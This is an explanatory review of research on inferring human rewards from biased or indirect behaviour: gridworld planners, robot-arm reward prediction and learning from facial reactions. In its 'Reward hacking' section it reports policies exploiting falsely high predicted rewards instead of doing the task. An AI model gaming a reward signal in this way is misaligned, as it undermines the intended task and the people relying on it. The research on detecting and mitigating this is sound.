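Algorithm 1, the version that uses known rewards, first trains the planner on the labelled tasks. Let f_θ(w, r) be the policy that the network outputs when its weights are θ, and let πᵢ be the demonstrator's policy on task i. The algorithm looks for

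θ = argmin_θ′ Σᵢ L(f_θ′(wᵢ, rᵢ), πᵢ)

where L is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives high probability to the actions that the demonstrator takes. The algorithm then freezes θ. Given the policy π on a new task with an unknown reward function, it looks for

r = argmin_r′ L(f_θ(w, r′), π)

Gradient descent performs both searches. In the second, it begins with a guess at the reward on every square, runs the network and compares the output with π. Because every operation in the network is differentiable, it can calculate how a small increase in each square's reward would change the loss. It then adjusts all the rewards slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. If a person in the corridor always heads right and stays on square 5, raising the reward on square 5 makes the network's output more like the person's behaviour on every square, so gradient descent keeps raising that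 reward. Shah and colleagues compare this to feature visualisation, in which researchers use the same method to find images that strongly activate parts of an image classifier.

Algorithm 2 works without known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It simulates an optimal agent on random tasks, trains the network to imitate that agent, and uses the trained network to make a first guess at the real demonstrator's rewards. It then adjusts the network's weights and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's policies better.

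This planner stays close to optimal only because training starts there. How far it drifts depends on incidental choices such as the step size and the length of training. Filan suggested penalising the distance from the optimal planner's weights instead, and Shah agreed that this would probably be easier to control.

### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on randomly generated 14×14 grids. Seven squares in each grid had a non-zero reward, which could be negative, and at least half of all squares were free of walls. The demonstrator could move in four directions or stay put, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. There were six types of demonstrator:

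- Optimal: maximises the expected return.
- Naive: discounts hyperbolically without foreseeing the consequences. It sets off for a large reward, passes a smaller one on the way and stays there.
- Sophisticated: discounts in the same way but knows it, and takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation.
- Myopic: plans only a few steps ahead and goes to nearby rewards.
- Overconfident: underestimates the risk of slipping and takes short paths beside penalty squares.
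- Underconfident: overestimates that risk and makes long detours.

Each type also had a noisy version, which used the Boltzmann formula to choose actions based on the values its biased planning produced. Algorithm 1 received 7,000 policies with known rewards and had to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. Algorithm 2 received 8,000 policies without rewards, plus 7,000 simulated policies from an optimal agent. The researchers ran everything 10 times with different random seeds.

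For comparison, they also trained the network on simulated agents that were either optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and used it to infer rewards from all twelve demonstrators. In the last comparison, they replaced the network with value iteration that was exact except for using the smooth maximum from Reddy and colleagues' equations, since gradient descent needs a differentiable planner.

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by computing the best policy for it and measuring the true reward that policy earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The standard errors are at most 3 percentage points.

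| Demonstrator | Network trained on optimal agents | Network trained on Boltzmann agents | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
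| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| Noisy optimal (Boltzmann) | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| Average | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

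### Where the gain comes from

Algorithm 1 recovered 89.5% of the attainable reward on average, compared with 79.7% when the researchers assumed Boltzmann behaviour and 67.0% when they assumed optimality. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that learning the planner is better than assuming an inaccurate one. The averages support this, but most of the gain comes from a few rows of the table.

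On the six demonstrators without noise, Algorithm 1 and the network trained on optimal agents both average 86.6%, so 7,000 examples of the demonstrator's actual bias brought no overall benefit. Much of Algorithm 1's advantage elsewhere comes from learning whether the demonstrator is noisy. An observer who knew only that could use the network trained on optimal agents for the noise-free demonstrators and the one trained on Boltzmann agents for the noisy ones, and would average 85.7%. Algorithm 1 averages 3.8 points more, nearly all of it from the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated demonstrators, where it recovers almost everything.

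The same two rows account for Algorithm 1's lead over Algorithm 2. On the other ten demonstrators, Algorithm 2 is slightly ahead, at 88.4% to 87.7%. Shah told Filan he had expected the known rewards to help much more. This may be partly because most of these demonstrators are fairly close to optimal, as Algorithm 2 assumes. Known rewards should help more with people whose behaviour is further from optimal, but this benchmark has no such demonstrators.

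Algorithm 1 also did better on the noisy version of a demonstrator than on the noise-free version in five cases out of six. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that mistakes can be informative. However, the algorithms received the demonstrator's complete policy, including the probability of every action on every square. Someone who watched a few noisy walks across the grid would have to estimate those probabilities from very little data. Shah and colleagues say their algorithms are easy to adapt to recorded trajectories, but they tested only full policies.

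### Training on one demonstrator and inferring from another

Shah and colleagues implemented the assumption of Boltzmann rationality by training the network on Boltzmann agents, rather than writing the formula into the program, so that every method would have the same approximation error. As a result, the two "assumed" columns also test the effect of a mismatch in the behaviour model alone, because the goals, grids and network stay the same.

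When the network is trained and tested on the same kind of demonstrator, it recovers 87.3% from optimal agents and 90.7% from Boltzmann agents. Algorithm 1, which is essentially the same experiment in these two cases, gets 86.9% and 91.4%. When the training and test demonstrators differ, the loss depends heavily on which kind the network was trained on. A network trained on Boltzmann agents recovers 73.9% from optimal agents, 13 points less than the matched network, while one trained on optimal agents recovers 8.5% from Boltzmann agents, 82 points less.

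This agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' advice to assume a lower β when in doubt. A likely explanation is that optimal agents never choose an action they value less than another, so a network trained on them can reproduce varied choices only with rewards that make the options about equally good. Such rewards give little guidance on where to go.

Noise does not always do so much harm, though. The network trained on optimal agents recovers 7.0% from noisy overconfident demonstrators but 86.7% from noisy underconfident ones. This difference is not predictable from the names of the biases, and anyone who wanted to know how much harm a mismatch does in a new setting would have to measure it there.

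Without noise, a mismatch in the kind of bias seems almost harmless. The network trained on optimal agents recovers between 82.8% and 88.0% from the five biased types. It does better than Algorithm 1, which trained on the right bias, for the myopic, overconfident and underconfident types.

The scoring method helps to explain this. Shah and colleagues suggest that as long as a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes optimality can work out which square that is. An agent that goes there and stays will then earn nearly the maximum. In the interview, Shah said that the score depended mainly on identifying the highest reward, and a little on knowing which rewards the agent could collect on the way. So the inferred rewards could be quite wrong on the other six reward squares without changing the score much. If somebody later walled off the best square, an agent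 would need to know which was second best, and these scores are a poor measure of whether it would.

### Does approximate planning cancel the gain?

Shah and colleagues' main conclusion is that the benefit of learning a demonstrator's biases is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network as the planner. They base this on results from optimal demonstrators, where the exact planner recovers 98.1%, Algorithm 1 recovers 86.9% and Algorithm 2 recovers 86.2%. The last figure appears to be a mistake, because it matches the results for a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards. Algorithm 2 adjusts both at once and gets 88.5%, which narrows its gap to the exact planner from about 12 points to about 10.

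With Algorithm 1, approximate planning loses 11 points on this one demonstrator. Learning the planner gains an average of 10 points over assuming Boltzmann behaviour and 22 over assuming optimality. These amounts are comparable, so "dwarfed" is too strong as a general statement.

The exact planner's assumption about noise is fairly accurate for the six noise-free demonstrators. It beats Algorithm 1 on all of them, averaging 96% to 87%, although it has the wrong model of five. On the six noisy demonstrators, where its assumption about noise is wrong, the exact planner averages 48%, while Algorithm 1, which learned an approximate planner from the right demonstrator, averages 92%. Over all twelve, the exact planner averages 71.9%, well below either learning method.

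The table lacks the fairest comparison, an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann rationality. Shah said in the interview that such a planner would do better than the network trained on Boltzmann agents. It might well beat Algorithm 1 on average too. But it could improve very little on the results for the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated demonstrators, where Algorithm 1 already recovers more than 98%. Those rows also show that approximate planning doesn't lose 11 points on every demonstrator.

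Part of the loss may come from the search for rewards. Every training task had seven reward squares, but the search can assign any reward to any square, and Shah and colleagues did not penalize complicated answers. Gradient descent can therefore reach reward functions unlike any in the training data, where the network may imitate the demonstrator poorly. An exact planner stays correct on such reward functions. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits a later result. Schwarzer and colleagues reran the benchmark with a direct method, which needs no such search, and it came close to the maximum for every demonstrator.

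Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve as differentiable planners did, and those planners have since improved substantially. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) describes one obstacle, which is that planning over longer distances takes more rounds, and training has to work backwards through each of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, added shortcuts between layers and could train networks with hundreds of layers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, reached 5,000 layers and solved mazes of 100×100 squares. Both projects aimed to produce good plans, which is easier than copying bad ones faithfully. Schwarzer and colleagues kept the original 2019 planner in their rerun, so it doesn't show how much a deeper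 planner would help Algorithm 1.

### Accurate predictions from wrong rewards

Shah and colleagues also tried Algorithm 2 without its optimal starting point, fitting a randomly initialised planner and the rewards at the same time. It recovered 2.6% of the attainable reward, about what an agent would get by pursuing a random reward function, since positive and negative rewards roughly balance out in these grids. The impossibility result predicts this kind of failure. The score was 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, so the inferred rewards apparently led to much the same policies whichever demonstrator the algorithm learned from.

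Yet the version without a starting point predicted behaviour best for all twelve demonstrators. The researchers moved the walls, kept the rewards where they were, and checked how often each combination of planner and inferred reward predicted the demonstrator's next action. For the optimal demonstrator, this version was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Algorithm 1. The exact planner, which had recovered 98.1% of the reward, was right only 25.7% of the time, hardly better than picking one of the five actions at random.

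Absolute accuracy means little here because a square often has several equally good actions and a method can predict only one. The ranking of the methods is more troubling. If a researcher had no known rewards to test against and chose the method that best predicted new behaviour, they would have picked the one whose rewards were almost worthless. Checking the inferred rewards on held-out labelled tasks would have exposed the problem.

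### Do people plan alike on similar tasks?

Both algorithms assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This is true of the simulated demonstrators because the same program generated all of a demonstrator's policies. Whether it is true of people is an empirical question, and testing it first requires a definition of "the same way".

Filan pressed Shah on this, and Shah said he couldn't write down a formal definition. He had in mind a reasonably simple planner that covers all the tasks. In the code, this means using one neural network for every task, since neural networks tend to learn simple patterns.

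Psychologists have found that people adapt how they plan to the problem. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave participants problems that required planning between one and eight subgoals ahead. Participants tended to start with a plan of the minimum depth that the problem required, whereas the myopic demonstrator always plans to the same depth.

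In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) varied how random the environment was. People spent less time on their first choice, the researchers' measure of planning effort, when the environment was more random. People also acted as if the world were deterministic instead of working out expected values. Someone who behaves like this in the gridworlds would resemble the overconfident demonstrator, and might plan less carefully in grids where moves slip more often.

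These findings rule out a fixed planning depth, but they are consistent with a single planner in Shah's sense. A network that receives the whole task as input could learn the simple rule "plan as far ahead as the problem requires", but only from examples that include both shallow and deep problems. If all the labelled tasks needed only two steps of planning, the data would fit a person who never looks further than two steps just as well as one who looks as far as necessary.

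*A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* reports that after enough training trials, participants' strategies were stable within an environment. The strategies differed between the study's four environments, roughly in line with which ones worked well in each. Labelled pairs from practised people may therefore carry over to more tasks of the same kind, but less reliably to tasks where a different strategy works better.

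Single traits can also change between tasks that seem similar. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, had 291 people aged 8 to 30 complete three simple learning tasks in one session. They fitted a model to each person's choices on each task. The average learning rate after good outcomes, which measures how strongly such an outcome changes a person's expectations, was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third. Decision noise, the inverse of β, was more than three times as high in one task as in another. People who were noisy in one task tended to be noisy in others, but there was no sign that people with high learning rates in one task also had high learning rates in others.

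These were learning tasks with two or three options, which are very different from planning a route, so the results bear only indirectly on the gridworlds. The results are more of a problem for methods that measure one number on a calibration task and use it elsewhere. A network that learns the whole planner could in principle learn how the noise depends on the task, but only if the labelled tasks vary in the features that affect the noise.

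Learning a person's whole planning process would take a lot of labelled behaviour. Algorithm 1 learned from 7,000 complete policies on grids with at least 98 open squares each, or at least 686,000 choices by one demonstrator. No participant could supply that many. Researchers would have to pool data from different people and assume that they all plan alike, which is a stronger assumption than that one person plans alike across tasks.

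The reward labels would also need to be chosen carefully. Filan mentioned a design from economics in which researchers pay participants in lottery tickets. For someone who maximises expected utility, doubling the number of tickets doubles their value, which is not necessarily true of doubling an amount of money. The reward is therefore known up to scale, at least for people who treat probabilities consistently. Overconfident or underconfident participants might not, and the labels would then contain the biases they are supposed to reveal.

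## How direct prediction performed on robot and gridworld tasks

In theory, a direct method's predictions approach the posterior mean reward as the training data grow. Schwarzer and colleagues tested such a method with limited data, in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds and on a simulated robot arm. The *Reinforcement Learning Journal* accepted the study for its 2026 volume. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments yet.

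Several robotics groups have recently trained reward models in a similar way. However, Schwarzer and colleagues point out that these models are given a description of the task, usually in a sentence, or learn from annotated demonstrations. They don't have to infer the task from behaviour that might be ambiguous or bad.

### The gridworld benchmark again

Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1 first learns a planner and then searches for rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues replaced both stages with a single network. For each grid square, the network receives the demonstrator's probability of taking each action there, the square's coordinates, and whether it is a wall. The network outputs a reward for every square at once, and training minimises the squared error between these outputs and the true rewards.

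The network is a U-Net, a design from medical imaging. It shrinks the map in steps to pick up large-scale patterns, then enlarges it again to produce an answer for each square. Unlike Algorithm 1's network, it has no planning procedure built in.

Schwarzer and colleagues trained on 5,000 of the 7,000 labelled policies in the original training set and used the other 2,000 to check progress during training and pick the best version of the network. They reran Algorithm 1 with the same split and the original code, and did 30 runs instead of 10.

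The direct method came close to the maximum for all twelve simulated demonstrators. On each, it did at least as well as Algorithm 1, which had averaged 89.5% in 2019.

Schwarzer and colleagues conjecture that their method does better because it doesn't have to learn a planner and then work backwards through it. This is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. A U-Net may be easier to train than the 2019 planning network, which Shah himself found hard to get working. A network that predicts rewards can also learn from the labels that every grid has only seven reward squares, whereas Algorithm 1's search doesn't use this fact. One could separate these explanations by training a U-Net to imitate the demonstrator and then searching through it as Algorithm 1 does.

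The rerun also left out the strongest competing method for noise-free demonstrators, Shah and colleagues' exact planner. The benchmark score depends mainly on finding the best square, so a score near the maximum does not mean the whole reward map is accurate.

### Two tasks for a robot arm

The robot experiments use recorded trajectories instead of complete policies, and the trajectories contain only what an observer would see, without the actions.

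The arm comes from Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, of which Schwarzer and colleagues used two. In reach, the arm must move its gripper to a goal point. In pick-place, it must pick up an object and carry it to the goal. The goal is a random point in a box 0.6 units wide, 0.3 deep and 0.25 high, and each attempt lasts 500 time steps.

Meta-World's reward function gives partial credit for progress, such as getting closer to the object and grasping it. The researchers added a bonus of 5 for success and rescaled the total to lie between −3 and 3. Pick-place is much harder to learn than reach because the network has to predict both the small rewards for grasping and the sudden jump at success.

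In the standard setup, the network trained on 1,280 tasks, each with its own goal, 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. The researchers then showed it behaviour from a new task and used its predictions as the reward function for reinforcement learning. The arm practised for 5 million steps on reach or 10 million on pick-place. They scored the resulting policy by its normalised goal proximity:

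proximity = 1 − (distance to the goal) / (distance at the start)

For reach, this is the gripper's distance, and for pick-place it is the object's. A score of 0 means the distance has not changed, and a negative score means it has grown. Because the score is an average over the whole attempt, even an excellent policy falls short of 1. If the arm spent 50 of the 500 steps getting hold of the object and then moved it to the goal instantly, it would score 0.9. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.957 on reach and 0.903 on pick-place, and these scores are a better standard of comparison than 1. All these figures are averages over 30 trials, each with a freshly sampled dataset.

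The scores are hard to compare with other work, partly because Schwarzer and colleagues changed the reward function. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports that many undocumented changes to Meta-World over the years have also made it difficult to compare algorithms fairly across papers. Those changes don't affect comparisons within Schwarzer and colleagues' paper, since all the methods ran on the same version.

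### The demonstrations

The researchers wrote scripts that indicate the goal in different ways:

- Noisy: the gripper heads for the goal for 150 steps, but at each step there is a probability ε that it heads for a random location instead.
- Offset: the gripper goes straight to a wrong position, which depends on the goal in a fixed way.
- Circling: the gripper starts in a random position and, over 250 steps, draws a circle of radius 0.1 around the mirror image of the goal.
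- Gesture: on a pick-place task, the gripper reaches towards the goal and never picks anything up.

The network received one demonstration per task for the offset class, 10 for circling, and 100 for noisy demonstrations and gestures, except in experiments that varied this number.

These scripts are much more regular than people. Each one follows a single rule, sometimes with random noise or a random starting position. A group of people would use several rules, and a person might switch rules during an attempt. The experiments therefore show that the method can learn one rule at a time, even a very strange one, but they are weaker evidence about how it would handle the mixture of rules that real users would follow.

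### Why a mirrored reach is as informative as a correct one

In the offset demonstrations, the gripper's horizontal target t depends on the goal's horizontal position g as follows:

t = o + α(g − o)

Here o is the point (0, 0.55), the centre of the region where goals can be, and α sets the size and direction of the offset. If the goal is at (0.2, 0.65), the gripper goes to the goal when α = 1 and to (−0.2, 0.45), on the opposite side of the centre, when α = −1.

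For any α other than 0, one can solve the equation for the goal:

g = o + (t − o)/α

An observer who knows that α is −1 and sees the gripper stop at (−0.2, 0.45) can work out that the goal is at (0.2, 0.65). The observer can locate the goal as precisely from the mirrored reach as from a correct one. Schwarzer and colleagues' network had to learn this relationship from the labelled tasks, and the policies trained on its rewards were close to optimal when the offset was reversible in this way.

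With α = 0, the gripper goes to (0, 0.55) whatever the goal is. Every horizontal goal position fits this behaviour equally well, so no method could infer the right one from it. Values of α near 0 also make the goal hard to infer. With α = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the gripper's stopping position becomes an error of 0.1 in the inferred goal.

So how badly someone performs the task matters less than whether different goals lead to different behaviour. This also explains why imitation failed so badly on the circling demonstrations. Schwarzer and colleagues trained three standard imitation methods for comparison. Behavioural cloning learns to copy the demonstrated actions. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) works similarly but also produces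 a reward function.

On reach, these methods scored −0.93, −1.81 and −1.58 respectively, while the direct method scored 0.93. A score of −1.81 means that the gripper was, on average, 2.8 times as far from the goal as when it started. One would expect this if the policy had successfully imitated someone circling the wrong place.

This comparison is uneven, however, because the imitation methods saw only the demonstrations for one task, with no reward labels and no other tasks from which to learn that the demonstrator mirrors the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues say they included these methods to illustrate what happens to methods that assume good demonstrations. They add that Meta-World breaks some of the methods' other assumptions, which might explain part of the poor results. The comparison shows that the labels are valuable, but not that direct prediction is the best way to use them. The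 rerun of Algorithm 1 is better evidence on that question because both methods had the same labelled pairs.

The network also needs to have trained on mirrored reaches to interpret them correctly. If a network that had learned to undo the mirroring then observed a person reaching straight for the goal at (0.2, 0.65), it would place the goal at (−0.2, 0.45) and send the arm to the wrong side of the table. In all of Schwarzer and colleagues' experiments, including those in the latest version of the paper, the training and test behaviour came from the same class, so none tested this kind of mismatch.

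### Noisy demonstrations

Noise removes information that an offset preserves. With ε = 0.87, the gripper heads for the goal in only about 20 of its 150 steps, and those steps aren't labelled. But the random steps don't favour any goal, so their effect shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Across 100 demonstrations, about 2,000 steps head for the same goal.

Schwarzer and colleagues varied the number of these very noisy demonstrations and found that the direct method did well even with one. It could do this because it had already learned, from other tasks, where goals can be and what the noise looks like, while the imitation methods had to learn each task from scratch. Even so, the direct method did substantially better with reversible offsets than with heavy noise.

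The network encodes each demonstration separately and combines the results with a set transformer, a network whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. When the researchers replaced the set transformer with simple addition, reward inference got slightly worse with larger numbers of demonstrations. The method therefore doesn't depend heavily on the set transformer, although the researchers mention that earlier, unpublished results showed a larger difference with less training data.

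### Gestures that never touch the object

In the gesture demonstrations, a gripper reached towards a spot. The network inferred from these gestures a reward function for training the arm to pick up the object and take it there. The resulting policies scored 0.822 on pick-place (standard error 0.051), compared with 0.903 (standard error 0.011) for policies trained on the true reward. The gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. All three imitation methods scored about −0.001, because imitating a gesture does not move the object.

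The network learned about grasping from the reward labels, not from the gestures, because every task in its training set was a pick-place task. The reward functions for these tasks differed only in the goal position, so the network had to infer just three numbers from each gesture.

This division of labour is an advantage because, if an engineer can describe the common part of a job well, a user only has to convey what is special about today's version. But the method then has to infer much less than in the gridworlds, where seven rewards of different sizes could be almost anywhere. The experiment also doesn't show that the method could tell from a gesture whether someone wants an object moved, cleaned or thrown away. For that, the training set would need tasks of all these kinds.

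The large standard error suggests the results varied a lot between trials. With 30 trials, a standard error of 0.051 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.28, compared with a standard deviation of 0.06 for policies trained on the true reward. Three trials at 0 and 27 at 0.91 would produce almost exactly the reported mean and standard error. Other patterns could too, but since 0.9 is near the ceiling, some trials must have gone much worse than the average. The average doesn't show how often the robot fails completely, which would matter to anyone who wanted to rely on it.

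### More tasks or more labels?

Schwarzer and colleagues varied the amount of training data using the circling demonstrations, on both reach and pick-place.

| Training tasks | Labels per task | Total labels | Reach | Pick-place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 12,800,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,280 | 1,000 | 1,280,000 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 128,000 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 320 | 10,000 | 3,200,000 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
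| 320 | 1,000 | 320,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 320 | 100 | 32,000 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 80,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The standard errors are at most 0.02 for reach and 0.09 for pick-place, so the four pick-place results with at least 320 tasks and 1,000 labels per task are too close to rank. The score of 0.77 with 320,000 labels may be no different from 0.78 with 12.8 million. With the smallest dataset, the arm barely moved the object towards the goal.

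On reach, a label helps more when it comes from a new task. The method scored 0.86 with 128,000 labels spread over 1,280 tasks, but only 0.81 with 800,000 labels from 80 tasks. More labels for the same task help the network learn how reward varies with the gripper's position. But each task has only one goal, so 80 tasks provide only 80 examples of how the demonstrator's circles relate to the goal.

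Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that for simple tasks like reach, people may be able to collect enough data by hand. If a person needs five seconds to judge how good one state is, labelling 8,000 states would take 11 hours, and 80,000 would take about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks. This seems feasible for a score of 0.79. The full set of 12.8 million labels would take one person almost nine years of full-time work.

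Human labels would be less accurate than those in the experiments, which came from the simulator's reward function. If researchers already have such a function for the training tasks, they can label as many states as they like with almost no effort, and the hard part is collecting behaviour on hundreds of different tasks. For most things that people care about, they don't have one and need to get the labels from somewhere else. Schwarzer and colleagues call learning from estimated rewards an important open problem.

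### Predicting goals or actions instead

The same network can predict goals or actions instead of rewards. In supervised goal inference, Schwarzer and colleagues trained it to output the goal's coordinates, and one of Meta-World's scripted controllers then carried out the task. In supervised action inference, they trained it to output the right action in each state, using labels from a scripted controller. Neither variant needs reinforcement learning on an inferred reward.

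The table compares the variants on the largest and smallest datasets of circling demonstrations. The goal variant needs only one label per task, the goal itself.

| Task and training data | Reward | Goal | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labels each | 0.930 | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| Reach, 80 tasks, 100 labels each | 0.495 | 0.927 | 0.859 |
| Pick-place, 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labels each | 0.784 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
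| Pick-place, 80 tasks, 100 labels each | 0.018 | 0.764 | 0.702 |

On small datasets, the other variants did far better than reward prediction. On reach, 80 goal labels did about as well as 12.8 million reward labels. The goal labels had a large advantage, because the scripted controller handles everything except choosing the destination. Still, the result shows that 80 tasks are enough for the network to learn to locate the goal from the circles. With so little data, the difficulty for reward prediction must therefore lie mostly in predicting accurate rewards around that goal, or in how the inaccuracies affect reinforcement learning.

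The result also counts against the paper's claim that the method infers rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allow. The circles contain enough information for the goal variant to score 0.972 on reach, compared with 0.930 for reward prediction. A better controller may explain part of that lead, but policies trained on the true reward also did better than reward prediction, at 0.957. The shortfall is small, though larger than the standard errors would explain. With noisy demonstrations, even a perfect method would remain somewhat unsure of the goal, so testing the claim would require calculating the best possible inference from those demonstrations.

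With gestures on pick-place, the goal and action variants scored 0.790 and 0.791, slightly below reward prediction, but with standard errors of only 0.002 and 0.003. Their scores seem to be limited to just below 0.8. The researchers had slowed the scripted arm on pick-place to stop it dropping the object, and a slow arm scores lower because the score is an average over the whole attempt. Reinforcement learning on an inferred reward doesn't have this limit and can find a faster way to do the task.

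Schwarzer and colleagues give two reasons to predict rewards even though doing so needs a lot of data. If the robot's environment changes, for example because the robot gets a different motor, engineers can train a new policy on the same reward function, whereas the old actions may no longer work. Rewards may also be easier to label than actions. Someone can recognise a tidy room without knowing which joint a robot should move next or how to describe tidiness as a short list of coordinates. The second reason does not apply to their own experiments, where a goal is a point in space, but it would apply to many jobs people might want such a robot to do.

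### Reward hacking

A reward function can be accurate almost everywhere and still produce the wrong behaviour, because reinforcement learning trains the policy to reach the states with the highest predicted reward, including those where the prediction is too high. Schwarzer and colleagues report that this sometimes happened when the labelled states did not cover all the regions the arm might explore. The network extrapolated rewards to the regions without labels, and some of its predictions created false peaks on which a policy could settle.

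To cover as many states as possible, the researchers labelled states from an arm that reached for random places on and around the table while opening and closing its gripper. This arm would rarely pick up the object by accident, so for pick-place they took a fifth of the states from a scripted arm that picked up the object and carried it to random positions. These states did not reveal the goal, but collecting them required a controller that could already do the task. Without such a controller in a new domain, labels for the states that matter most would be harder to get.

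In pick-place, the network was also too small to fit the whole reward function accurately, even where labels existed, so training had to trade some errors off against others. Under squared error, an error of 1 in the reward for success adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1 in the rewards for approaching and grasping. Training therefore improved the fit to the success reward by making the fit to the small ones worse.

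An arm learning from scratch depends first on the small rewards for approaching the object and closing the gripper, because it has to do both before it can reach the success reward. When the rewards for these early steps were misleading, policies often failed to grasp the object at all, even though training had reduced the network's average error as far as it could. Measuring the error on held-out labels would not have revealed the problem.

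The researchers responded by gradually raising the share of pick-place states during training from 5% to 20%, which gave the small rewards more weight. They found most of their settings through extensive trial and error rather than a systematic search. That is common in robot learning, but it was possible here only because the simulator made it easy to train a policy, see it fail and try again. Occasional failures to grasp would also be consistent with the large variation between trials on pick-place. The goal and action variants, which have no reward to exploit, varied much less.

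The common safeguard of keeping the trained policy close to the demonstrations does not help here, because a policy that stays close to a gesture never picks up the object. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the policy close to the labelled states instead, or repeatedly labelling the states that the arm visits during training and updating the network, but they tested neither idea. The second would also need someone to provide rewards for the new task, which the method is supposed to infer, unless the extra labels come only from practice on the training tasks.

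## Reading rewards from facial reactions

People also reveal what they want when they watch somebody else act. For example, a viewer may wince as a robot heads for a glass vase. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to infer rewards from such reactions. The behaviour is the viewer's facial expressions, and the labels are the rewards an agent earned while the viewer watched. Real expressions don't follow a script, so they are a harder test of what a system can learn from labelled pairs than the scripted gestures that Schwarzer and colleagues simulated.

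### Giving viewers a stake

The agent was a simulated taxi on an 8×8 grid, in a game called Robotaxi. It gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Cui and colleagues tied viewers' pay to the score to make them care about it. Each of the 17 participants, mostly computer science students, started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three episodes. They won or lost a dollar for every point the taxi gained or lost, and exchanged their remaining chips for a gift card at the end.

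Participants first drove the taxi themselves to get to know the game. They also chose which vehicle to lease. The choice affected only how the taxi looked, but the researchers hoped it would make people more invested in the taxi's success.

The researchers made the taxi drive badly, so viewers saw plenty of gains and losses. After each pick-up or crash, it headed for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random. It also sometimes changed course halfway, which the researchers expected to provoke more reactions.

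The payments make the reward labels accurate only if viewers care mainly about the money. If someone enjoys a crash more than they mind losing five dollars, they will smile, and the network will learn from a smile labelled −5.

### From a face to a reward

Before settling on a design, six of the researchers tried to rank the three kinds of object by reward themselves, watching participants' faces next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were. They scored the rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and guessing averages 0. The six averaged 0.21. The best scored 0.57 and was the only one to beat guessing significantly after a correction for multiple tests. Faces therefore contain some information about rewards, but most of the six found it hard to use.

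The system extracts features with OpenFace, a program that measures head pose and facial muscle movements in each video frame. It subtracts a running average from the head pose because people sit in different positions. To detect nods and head shakes, it calculates how fast the head moves back and forth over the last 50 frames. It then merges neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each feature. The network receives 13 merged frames, starting at the moment of the pick-up or crash, and outputs a probability for each of the rewards +6, −1 and −5.

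The researchers also trained the network to tell gains from losses and to predict gestures, such as frowns and eye-rolls, that two of them had marked by hand.

The network's input never includes the game. This is essential because the reward function was the same in every training episode, so a network given the game might learn that passengers are good and ignore the face. Without the game, the network has to learn how faces differ between gains and losses, which can also help when the rewards are unknown.

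Smiles were common in the recordings but did not correlate strongly with either gains or losses. Several earlier systems treated every smile as approval, and researchers can use labelled pairs to show when that assumption is wrong. Faces also looked much the same after a loss of 1 as after a loss of 5, so they are better evidence of whether an event was good or bad than of how bad it was.

Cui and colleagues also tried to predict subtler quantities, such as whether an action was optimal or how much reward it would lead to later. On new data, these networks did no better than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect this is because a face barely changes from one step of the game to the next, while the correct label can change completely.

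### Recorded and live reactions

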